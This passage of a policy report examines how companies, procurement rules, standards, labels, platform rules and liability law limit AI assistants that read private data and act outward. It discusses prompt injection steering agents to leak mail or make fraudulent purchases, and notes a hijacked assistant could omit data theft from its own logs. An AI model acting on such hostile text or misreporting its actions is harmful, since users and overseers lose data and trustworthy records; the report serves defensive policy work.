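Organisations also bear more of the loss than individuals do. In the earlier worked example, the buyer preferred the restrained product once they counted more than two thirds of the harm. A person whose inbox mostly exposes other people might count a quarter of it, while a company that stands to lose trade secrets and customers might count three quarters and would then choose the restrained product.

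The people inside a company don't share an assistant's gains and losses evenly. A security chief takes the blame for a leak but gets little credit for the hours an assistant saves, while a salesperson who connects an assistant to the customer database saves time and bears little of the loss if the data leaks. The security chief is therefore likely to block too much and the salesperson to install too much, so neither a ban nor employees' attempts to get around it reliably show what is good for the company.

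### Bans on OpenClaw and AI browsers

In January 2026 Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his start-up to keep the AI agent OpenClaw away from the company's machines and accounts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. In the same report, a Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a ban by Meta itself, but the executive in Wired's report was addressing his own team.

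These employers were refusing an unvetted tool with known flaws and no seller to sign a contract, so they might have accepted the same abilities from a supplier they trusted. CloudOne Digital went further in its *Company-Wide Security Alert*, objecting that such tools, unlike typical chatbots, act for the user by connecting to email, reading and writing files, running commands and installing extensions. This objection to combining the abilities would apply to a well-made product too.

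Meta launched Muse, its own assistant modelled on OpenClaw, about seven months after the Wired report. Meta may have believed that Sentinel and its other protections solved the problem, but the episode also fits the theory that a company is more careful with its own files than with its customers'.

In December 2025, analysts at Gartner, a research firm whose advice many large companies follow, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", a category that includes Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the analysts worried about prompt injection, stolen passwords, agents making expensive purchasing mistakes, and employees having the browser complete their compulsory security training. They also complained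 that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security.

Gartner advised companies to wait until they could manage the risks, not to look for a browser with fewer abilities. A company that followed this advice might buy the full bundle a year later, once the defences had improved. The advice also predates the large gains in resistance in summer 2026, so it is weak evidence of what security chiefs want now.

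*Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, argues that a blanket ban is futile because employees everywhere already use these tools. In late 2025, the security company Cyberhaven reported that about 28% of the organisations it monitored had at least one employee with Atlas installed. This gives the objection some support, but it doesn't establish widespread defiance, because a single installation is enough to count an organisation. If every organisation had 1,000 employees, and one employee in 3,000 installed Atlas independently of the others, about 28% of organisations would have at least one installation. The figure also doesn't show how many of the employees with Atlas had permission to install it.

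A ban can increase risk if people switch to personal accounts that their employer can't supervise. A ban that stops 80% of use still increases the total risk if the remaining use is more than five times as dangerous as supervised use would have been. To tell whether a ban would help, an employer needs to know how many people would get around it and what they would use instead.

### Surveys of security staff

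Surveys of security professionals usually come from companies that sell security products. In 2025 Dimensional Research surveyed 353 technology professionals for SailPoint, whose software controls who can use company systems. Of these, 96% considered AI agents a growing risk and 98% said their organisations planned to expand their use of agents within a year, so at least 94% gave both answers.

SailPoint benefits if companies are both worried about agents and determined to use them, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. Still, the consumer polls showed a similar pattern, with many people using agents they distrusted. The figures suggest that worried organisations look for ways to control agents rather than do without them, if they act on their plans.

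It would be more useful to ask security chiefs what they have switched off, such as an assistant's permission to send mail. Sellers could count these restrictions from their customers' settings without a survey.

### Administrators' controls

Sellers have responded to business customers by offering controls that an administrator sets for everyone in the organisation. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations first. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, Enterprise customers got the browser only if an administrator switched it on. Company-managed ChatGPT workspaces also have the stricter approval rules described earlier.

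Anthropic also seems to treat large customers differently, since it did not list Enterprise among the plans where auto mode became the default.

Some strict defaults exist for organisations, as the theory predicts, but they may have more than one cause. Large companies often want to schedule any major change themselves, whether or not it is dangerous. Some strict defaults are also easy to loosen, including the approval rules for company agents in ChatGPT. Smaller companies may get less protection, because Anthropic's Team plan gives them the same auto mode default as consumers.

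The controls vary in precision. With a switch that turns the whole browser on or off, an administrator must accept all of its features or none. Other controls apply to individual apps or actions, so an administrator can allow an assistant to search the calendar but not to invite outsiders to meetings. The Frontier Model Forum describes a compromise for connectors, in which developers vet the tools in a directory but companies can still add their own. An unlisted tool can run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before it receives real data.

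### Government purchasing rules in December 2026

Governments publish many of their purchasing terms, so outsiders can check what some of the largest buyers ask for. US agencies follow two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The older, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), sets general policy on matters such as competition, data rights and dependence on one supplier. It was issued three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent.

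The newer memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is mainly about keeping ideological bias out of language models. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or system, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. The memo contains no requirement about what an agent may read, send or buy. It suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds features, which would help an agency whose chatbot later gained agent features. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

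The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has come closer to regulating agents. It published a draft contract clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA used a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is still to come, and until then GSA can withdraw the clause like any other policy.

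The GSA's final AI contract clause explicitly covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting vendor terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also covers document and office software with AI features, whereas the June draft excluded models built into common products such as word processors, where many employees are likely to encounter an assistant that can read their files.

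The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had two terms relevant to agents' permissions. Contractors could not let government data leave the agreed premises or services without the agency's written consent. A system that used agentic processes also had to "summarize intermediary steps from data input to data output" and make the summary available for audit. The draft did not separate permission to read data from permission to send it. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft kept the requirement for an auditable record of agentic steps.

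Under the final clause, the government may run its own automated tests for safety and "other factors", and suspend a model at any time. An agency could therefore test an assistant against prompt injection before giving it access to mail, though the clause doesn't require this. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. A seller that loosened an approval rule might therefore have to tell its government customers, even if it didn't tell consumers.

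Most of the public argument was about issues other than agents' permissions. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the people reacting to the final clause mainly discuss ideological bias and the definition of government data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about how officials would interpret "unsolicited ideological content". Agents' permissions may have received little attention because they are less controversial, or because few agencies yet let an assistant send mail by itself.

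FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal use, uses a general catalogue of security controls, including limiting access, guarding network boundaries and keeping logs. These controls are relevant to assistants, but a well-defended cloud service can still offer an assistant that reads private mail and sends messages. European guidance is also general. Under the UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025, departments should keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The EU's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, cover logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A buyer who wanted an assistant that could read mail but not send it would still have to write that term into the contract.

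### A model requirement

A useful requirement would list an assistant's abilities and who controls each one. The buyer would also need to be able to check it without trusting the seller. The version below covers the main risks in plain language.

| Subject | What the contract would demand | How the buyer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grants | Permission to read a mailbox or file store does not include permission to send, edit, delete or pay, and an administrator can withdraw each permission by itself | Give a test account read access only, tell the assistant to send a message, and confirm in the mail system's records that nothing left |
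| Outbound allow-list | The assistant can contact only recipients and sites on a list the customer controls, and software outside the model enforces the list | Set up an unlisted website, try to make the assistant reach it through links, images, redirects and uploads, and look for visits in the site's log |
| Fixed limits on by default | New accounts start with these limits, and new features arrive switched off | Open a fresh account after each major update and compare its settings with the contract |
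| Complete action log | Software outside the model records every outside request and every change, with its time, account, destination, data and approver, and the assistant cannot edit the record | Run a scripted day of work and match the log against mail and network records |
| Independent test | A tester the seller does not control attacks the product as sold, using attacks the seller has not seen, and repeats the test for each major model | Read the full report, confirm that it covers the version in use, and run a smaller test with new attacks |

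Separate grants for reading and sending mail should be easy to implement for an assistant that uses connectors, because Google's and Microsoft's mail systems already treat the two as different permissions. They are harder to enforce in a browser, where an assistant that opens a logged-in webmail page can use every button on it. The buyer would have to block webmail sites in the assistant's browser and make the assistant use the connector instead.

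The allow-list has to cover the seller's own services as well as third-party websites, or it will have the same gap as Claude Cowork's. Some developers use a looser safeguard, described by the Frontier Model Forum, in which an agent automatically opens only web addresses that are already publicly indexed. This blocks an address that an attacker has just composed to carry stolen text. It is easier than maintaining a list, but it doesn't give the customer control over which sites the agent visits.

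A log is only useful if something other than the model writes it. The GSA drafts required assistants to summarise their own steps, but a hijacked assistant could leave out the data theft. Complete logs are also a risk because they contain private material, so the customer would need to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

The contract should state how many attempts the independent tester makes. By the shortcut explained earlier, if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, again with no successes. The tester should also report how often the product blocks harmless work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks, so different testers' results may be hard to compare.

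These demands would hinder some jobs. A sales team, for example, has to write to people who aren't on any list. It could use an assistant that can contact anyone but can't open confidential files, while the finance team uses one that can read everything but write only to known suppliers. Another approach is to grant each permission for one task and revoke it afterwards. The Forum notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. A buyer could approve written exceptions for such tasks, so that it at least knows which ones still combine all three abilities.

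Smaller buyers may not be able to get terms like these. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a practitioner recommends that private companies copy the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change, access to the new model and the right to test it, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. GSA's March draft asked for access to a major new model at least 30 days before the old one was withdrawn, and 15 days for a minor one. A small company could ask for the same period to repeat its own checks. It could also buy a product that already satisfied a larger customer.

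### What purchasing rules achieved elsewhere

The best-known success is Energy Star, a label the US Environmental Protection Agency created in 1992 for computers that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton gave federal agencies 180 days to start buying only computers, monitors and printers that qualified, with exceptions for cost, performance and agencies' missions. His order also required manufacturers to ship the equipment with its low-power feature switched on. The federal government was then the world's largest buyer of computers, and within a few years most new models qualified.

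The order was only partly responsible for this success. Manufacturers had already developed power-saving technology for laptops, adding it to desktops cost little, and several large companies had joined the programme before the order. Buyers also saved electricity without giving anything up. The government was asking for a change that the market could easily make. Similarly, it would be easier for the market to adopt logs and separate grants than to remove the send button.

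Office surveys by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later found that most desktop computers left on overnight weren't asleep. The computers had a sleep feature, but often somebody had turned it off or other software kept the machine awake. A buyer of AI assistants should therefore check settings in daily use as well as on delivery.

Another reason to expect less from a purchasing rule for assistants is that their limits are software settings, so a seller can easily give government customers strict ones and leave everyone else's alone. A computer manufacturer would rather make one power supply for all its customers, so the government's demand also changed what households bought. The strict defaults for some business customers suggest that assistant sellers would set different limits for different customers. A purchasing rule could still help consumers indirectly, by paying for the engineering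 and proving that the limits work.

Software security attestations are a less encouraging precedent. In September 2022 OMB began requiring companies that sold software to the government to sign statements that they followed certain secure development practices. The standard form appeared 18 months later, in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB withdrew the whole requirement on 23 January 2026, 22 months after the form appeared.

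Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the software attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the attestation form. Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, arguing that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard and produce the evidence anyway.

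If Lipner is right, the form put little burden on careful companies but changed little about what they did. Any large effect would have had to come from careless companies, and the rule's penalty for them was weak. An agency could keep using software whose maker was unable to attest if the agency asked OMB for more time, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). There is no published count of how many companies improved their practices because of the form, so Vought's word "unproven" is fair, although OMB didn't prove that the rule had failed either.

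A buyer could check with a power meter whether an Energy Star computer used 30 watts, but had to trust a signed attestation about development practices. The attestations also rested on memos that a new administration could cancel. The government had already dropped a plan to write them into the main federal purchasing regulation, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes. GSA's AI clause will be similarly easy to cancel until the agency finishes formal rulemaking, so sellers may hesitate to redesign products around it.

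### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A powerful buyer can also use its contracts to remove limits on how an AI system is used. GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would not have required vendors to retrain their models, but it would have restricted the filters and guardrails they could apply in use.

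The GSA's draft AI clause followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

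A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

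Anthropic's conditions concerned what a customer may do with a model, while restraint here means limits on what an assistant can read and where it can send data. A government could reject Anthropic's conditions and still want restraint, since it has its own secrets to protect. The March draft shows how the two can be confused. It defined a system's outputs to include any "action produced by the AI System", so a vendor whose own policy stopped an agent from emailing unknown recipients might have broken the rule. An agency's own allow-list would have been safe, because the agency had chosen it.

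GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June, after industry objected strongly. The appeals court's reasoning may have a longer effect. If a vendor's control over its model counts as a security risk, vendors have a reason to avoid limits that only they can change. Limits that the customer sets, inspects and enforces are less likely to cause this conflict, and they would keep working if the vendor later relaxed its own policies.

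## Security standards, labels and platform rules

Few buyers can negotiate terms like GSA's, so the rest would have to rely on other limits on assistants, such as standards, labels and platform rules. A standard sets out what makers should do, and a label shows buyers that somebody has checked a product. A platform rule is a condition that a company holding the data, such as a mail provider or phone maker, imposes before giving other software access. Platform rules are the strongest of these tools, and the easiest for their owners to abuse, because makers can ignore a voluntary standard or do without a label, but an assistant that Google turns away cannot use Gmail's official interface.

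### Standards in December 2026

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has done the most detailed work on permissions. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing login and permission standards to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, known as "least privilege", when nobody can fully predict what those will be. They also asked how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

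OAuth, one of the standards the project would use, shows how such a limit works. When a user connects an assistant to a mailbox, the mail provider shows the user which permissions the assistant is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that the assistant sends with each request. The provider refuses any request the token does not cover, so an assistant with a read-only token cannot send mail through that connection, even if a stranger's message causes it to try. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about the project, recommends short-lived, narrow tokens. It also describes an OAuth extension that allows more precise requests. For example, an assistant could request permission to write to one airline for one day.

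Consumers may benefit little from this work soon. Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside companies and left individuals' agents for possible later work. According to NIST's post, consumers are harder to protect because many give an agent their own password, and websites then struggle to tell the agent from its owner. The post concludes that the secure option must also be the easy one. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and NIST still plans a full practice guide.

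NIST is also revising the terms it uses for attacks. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Maia Hamin and four co-authors, is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and should inform later standards. Shared definitions would help people drafting contracts or laws that cover prompt injection, but they do not require a maker to remove anything.

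The lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, come closer to recommending restraint. In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published a list of ten leading risks for agents, reviewed by a board that included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that many of the ten risks arise when an agent can mistake untrusted content for instructions, combine tools and act with somebody else's identity, which is very nearly the full bundle.

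OWASP's separate list for language model applications, updated in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it there even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it. They may overrate the danger, or victims may rarely discover how their data got out. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on "excessive agency", which is now third. Zenity sells protection for agents, but if Bargury is right, there is stronger evidence for limiting what an agent can do than for any particular defence against hostile text.

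OWASP has also taken over a technical standard that could enforce such limits. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which an agent's software must pause and check a separate set of rules. A company could write one outbound allow-list and use it with agents from several makers, but it would still have to decide whether to have a list and what to put on it.

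ETSI, a European standards body, published its AI security standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It contains 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* lists indirect prompt injection among the threats it addresses. ETSI based the work on a British code of practice, which requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function and to assess their risks. This requirement would stop a calendar assistant from requesting bank records, but it would hardly restrict the maker of a full bundle, because an assistant sold to handle refunds and rebook flights needs all three abilities to work as advertised.

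Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its government launched in January 2026, is voluntary too. It lists access to sensitive data, access to outside systems and the power to change things among the factors that make an agent riskier, and recommends setting limits on tools and autonomy before deployment. An organisation that followed it carefully would notice that it was about to combine all three abilities, but could still go ahead if it had considered the risk and added controls.

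The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess a product's security risks and, based on that assessment, ship it with secure default settings, limit it to processing the data it needs and keep its attack surface small. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

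The Act does not forbid products from combining the three abilities, but a regulator might still argue that an assistant that sends mail unprompted out of the box lacks secure defaults. Most makers will assess their own products, while browsers, password managers and smart-home assistants face stricter procedures. Building a browser into a larger product does not automatically put that product in the stricter class, so an agent inside a chat app may get an easier assessment than the same agent sold as a browser.

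| Work | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the full bundle |
|---|---|---|
| NIST on agent identity | Concept paper and blog posts, with a practice guide planned | Would help companies limit it; consumer agents come later, if at all |
| NIST on attacks | Draft open for comment | None directly |
| OWASP lists | Published, voluntary | Recommend limiting autonomy and permissions |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Risk assessment, with permissions tied to function |
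| Singapore's framework | Published, voluntary | Risk assessment, with recommended limits |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force, with main duties from December 2027 | Compulsory risk assessment and secure defaults; no rule on the combination |

None of these standards, labels or platform rules would by itself take an assistant that combines private data access with outbound action off the market. The standards are also poorly connected to legislation. The Estonian standards body's entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no linked EU directive or regulation. When the EU formally links a standard to a law, makers that follow the standard can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements, but ETSI's AI standard does not yet give them this benefit.

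### Whether labels change products

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for connected home devices in October 2020, with four levels. The first two rely mainly on the maker's declaration, starting with basics such as unique default passwords and software updates. For the third, a laboratory also analyses the device's software, and for the fourth, it tries to break into the device. Makers have labelled hundreds of products, and Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise the labels, so one assessment can help a maker in several countries.

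The number of labels does not show how many products improved, because makers can submit devices that already pass. The clearest evidence of improvement concerns Wi-Fi routers, for which Singapore made the lowest level compulsory in April 2021. A maker must now fix a router that falls short before selling it there. However, this effect comes from the legal minimum and hardly required a label.

The United States has had more trouble starting its label scheme. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 as a voluntary label for connected devices, and the White House launched it in January 2025. That summer the Commission began investigating the lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, over its ties to China. UL Solutions stepped down in December 2025, before shoppers had seen the mark on any product. An executive order of June 2025 had kept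 a plan to require the mark, by 4 January 2027, on connected consumer devices sold to federal agencies, which would have given makers a reason to apply. The scheme has not yet produced evidence on whether a label changes products.

A label that reaches the market can still mislead people. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for abuses such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor considered 5.4% of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

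The seal probably attracted shops that were already dishonest rather than making any shop behave worse. Suppose the seal costs a shop $1,000 a year (the figures here are invented). A well-known honest shop gains only $500 from it, because customers already trust the shop, while an obscure dishonest one gains $5,000. If both can pass the check, only the dishonest shop buys the seal. If a stricter check would force that shop to give up practices worth $10,000 a year, it would no longer apply, and the seal would start to attract honest newcomers who need a way to prove themselves.

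Edelman's other results fit this explanation. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked its applicants more thoroughly, were slightly more trustworthy than average. TRUSTe's checks were weaker than it had promised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of sites it had certified, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. However, SiteAdvisor tested for general bad behaviour, whereas TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could deserve its seal and still send spam.

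A "secure AI assistant" seal based on a questionnaire would invite the same problem. An unknown maker with poor defences would gain a great deal from it, while OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little because buyers already know their names. Device buyers would apparently pay for protections they can understand on a label, which makes a lax seal more profitable and therefore more dangerous.

### Platform rules for private data

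Google's platform rules make it more expensive for developers to offer apps that read users' mail. In October 2018 Google announced that apps reading Gmail would have to show that their features needed the access, and that apps handling the data on their own servers would need a security assessment by an outside firm. Google first estimated the cost at $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Cheaper assessments have since become available, but developers have to repeat them every year.

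At the end of March 2019, the automation service IFTTT responded by dropping every Gmail feature that started from an incoming message, as well as one that created drafts. It kept the features that only sent mail, because Google puts permission to send in a less restricted class than permission to read. The platform rule therefore separated private access from outbound action in a widely used product, which no label in this section has clearly done. IFTTT's users lost some convenient automations, whether or not anyone would have misused them.

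Google adopted its rule in response to worries about companies misusing people's mail, so it does not address hijacked assistants very well. It places no special limit on apps that both read and send mail, and a single Gmail permission allows both. The assessment is derived from OWASP's checklist for ordinary web applications, so passing it is poor evidence that an assistant can withstand prompt injection. Apps that keep the data on the user's device can avoid the assessment. An assistant that opens Gmail in a browser with the owner's login avoids both the rule and the assessment.

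Since November 2025, Apple's App Store rules have required apps to clearly disclose when they will share personal data with third parties, including "third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. The rule affects a diary app that sends its users' entries to OpenAI, but it has much less effect on an assistant whose maker also runs the AI, as Meta does with Muse. It also adds one more prompt, which people may approve as quickly as all the others, and it doesn't limit what the assistant can do with the data afterwards.

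The iPhone's operating system protects users more firmly than Apple's disclosure rule does. It kept Muse out of Signal messages without users having to read a warning or understand prompt injection.

### Websites that refuse agents

Some websites try to keep agents out altogether. The restaurant-booking service Resy has deleted accounts in its campaign against automated bookings, which penalizes the diner rather than the maker of the assistant. Amazon instead sued an assistant's maker, Perplexity, in November 2025, alleging that the company's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts without Amazon's permission while disguising itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

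In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, drawing a distinction between the customer's permission and Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If Amazon's view prevails, a user's consent will not be enough to let an assistant use a website that refuses it, and assistant makers will have to negotiate with each large site or stop offering tasks there.

Refusals of this kind can prevent mistaken or fraudulent purchases on the sites that issue them. They do almost nothing to prevent data theft, because an attacker who wants an assistant to send someone's inbox to a website will make sure the site lets the assistant in. The companies that hold the private data are much better placed to prevent exfiltration than the shops where an assistant makes purchases.

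### When the platform sells an assistant too

Amazon had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, when it sued Perplexity, and it earns money from ads that an agent may never look at. Google sells Gemini, which works inside Gmail without the outside assessment that Google requires of other developers. These companies may be worried about both security and competitors, and a rule that addresses both concerns is hard for outsiders to judge.

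In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026, but kept its own Meta AI in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened an investigation. The ban does not seem designed to prevent prompt injection, since Meta AI is also exposed to it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies to give rivals free and effective access to the same features of a phone's operating system that their own services use. The companies may take security measures only if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify what Google must do to give competing AI services the same access to Android that Gemini has. Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones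 arose from a dispute over the same law.

Competition law could therefore give more assistants both private data access and outbound action, including some with weaker defences than the platform's own. But it does not oblige a platform to open a mailbox to rivals without conditions. The platform has to show that its condition protects users, which is much easier if its own assistant meets the condition too. If Google limited outgoing mail to regular correspondents for Gemini and for every rival, the rule would be difficult to challenge as favouritism. It would also make Gemini less useful, so Google's willingness to adopt it would be some evidence that Google believes in it.

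### Checking permissions and checking resistance

A rule can limit what an assistant is able to do, or it can require the assistant to resist attack. Limits are much easier to check. An inspector can see from an assistant's access token whether it may send mail, and a request that is refused today will be refused again tomorrow. The inspector also has to test links, images and the maker's own servers, which earlier cases showed can provide a way around the limit. But each of these routes is either open or closed, and a new model cannot get through a closed one.

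A short test is a poor measure of how often an assistant resists attacks. Suppose a label requires an assistant to withstand 50 independent attacks. An assistant that fails against 5% of attacks would pass about 8% of such tests. If its maker could take the test five times and publish the best result, it would have a 33% chance of earning the label. Careless makers have the most to gain from retaking the test, which is a new form of Edelman's problem. Testers can reduce this problem by using more attacks, publishing the result of every attempt and keeping the attacks secret, all of which cost money.

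Test results also go out of date. A Singapore device label can last up to three years, whereas OpenAI published system cards for three successive models between July and November 2026. If each model needed a thorough test costing $50,000, the three tests would cost 1.5 cents per customer for a maker with 10 million customers and $75 per customer for a maker with 2,000. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) warns that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, and a compulsory resistance test is an example. A rule on permissions would usually cost less, since a small maker can rely on the mail provider to enforce much of it.

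Permission rules also have a serious drawback, because they treat well-defended and poorly defended assistants alike. This matters more as models get harder to fool. Resistance tests are better at distinguishing between makers and rewarding those who invest in defences.

A permission rule applied where the private data is held fits best, with tests for makers that want more freedom. A mail provider could let any assistant read messages and write to people the user already corresponds with, but require a recent independent test with published results before an assistant could write to strangers. The provider's token can't control what the assistant does on the web, so the annual assessment would have to cover that too. The assessor could put a hostile message in a test mailbox and check whether the assistant contacted an unlisted site.

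Such a rule would not cover people who give an agent their passwords, at least until websites can recognise an agent that logs in as its owner. It would also give the mail provider power over its rivals, particularly through the test, because the provider could raise the pass mark whenever a competitor came close to it. An outside body should therefore set the pass mark and apply it to the provider's own assistant as well. The permission rule needs less supervision, since a rival that suspects unfair treatment can compare the access its token grants with the access the provider gives itself.

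## Liability and insurance

Liability law determines who pays when an attack on an assistant succeeds. A maker that had to pay would have a reason to prevent harm even if its customers never asked about security, but at present makers seldom pay. When a stranger tricks an assistant into buying something, the user usually bears the loss at first but may be able to pass it on to a shop or a bank. When a stranger gets the assistant to leak the user's emails, the user and the people who wrote to them usually bear the loss themselves.

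### A wrongful purchase

Suppose a user in the United States asks Muse to find headphones. A hostile web page steers Muse to a fake shop, Muse proposes a $400 purchase, the user approves it, and nothing arrives.

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, the user approves each total in the chat, and at shops that don't accept Link, Muse receives a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. If a user approves a $400 purchase by a hijacked assistant, the assistant therefore can't charge another $4,000 to the same card, but the user still loses the $400.

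Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 20 October, make the user responsible for everything a connected agent buys, "whether those transactions were intended by you or not". This includes purchases caused by bugs, hallucinations and misread instructions, with an exception only for Stripe's own technical failures. The terms also exclude agents' purchases from Link's protection against unauthorised transactions, so a user can request that protection if a thief orders something with their stolen login, but not if the thief gets the user's own assistant to order it.

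Stripe has a reasonable argument for this rule, since it neither builds the assistant nor controls what it reads, but the user doesn't control what it reads either. Meta's terms also make users responsible for what Muse does. In March 2026, Meta adopted a similar rule for Moltbook, an agent social network it had bought, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

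Consumer law can override such terms. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and sets a similar limit for debit cards if the customer reports the problem quickly. It is unclear whether a hijacked assistant's purchase counts as unauthorised, and no court appears to have settled the question. A cardholder who lends a card to a friend is usually responsible for what the friend buys, and an assistant with permission to shop is in a similar position. But federal rules treat a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal used fraud to get the customer's access details, and prompt injection resembles that kind of fraud. The user's approval of the $400 weakens the claim that the purchase was unauthorised.

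The user has a better chance of getting the money back by arguing that the headphones never came. Credit card rules let a cardholder dispute a charge for undelivered goods, and the card company can then recover the money from the shop's bank. Link sometimes pays the shop with a separate card and has the user reimburse it, which may complicate the dispute. Stripe decides refund requests case by case.

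In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a payment the customer confirmed usually counts as authorised. Since October 2024, however, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme is written for cases in which the criminal deceives the customer, so it is uncertain whether deceiving the customer's AI assistant would count.

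Approval prompts help companies argue that the user agreed to the purchase. If the user bears the whole loss after approving by reflex, a seller can benefit legally from a prompt that doesn't protect users.

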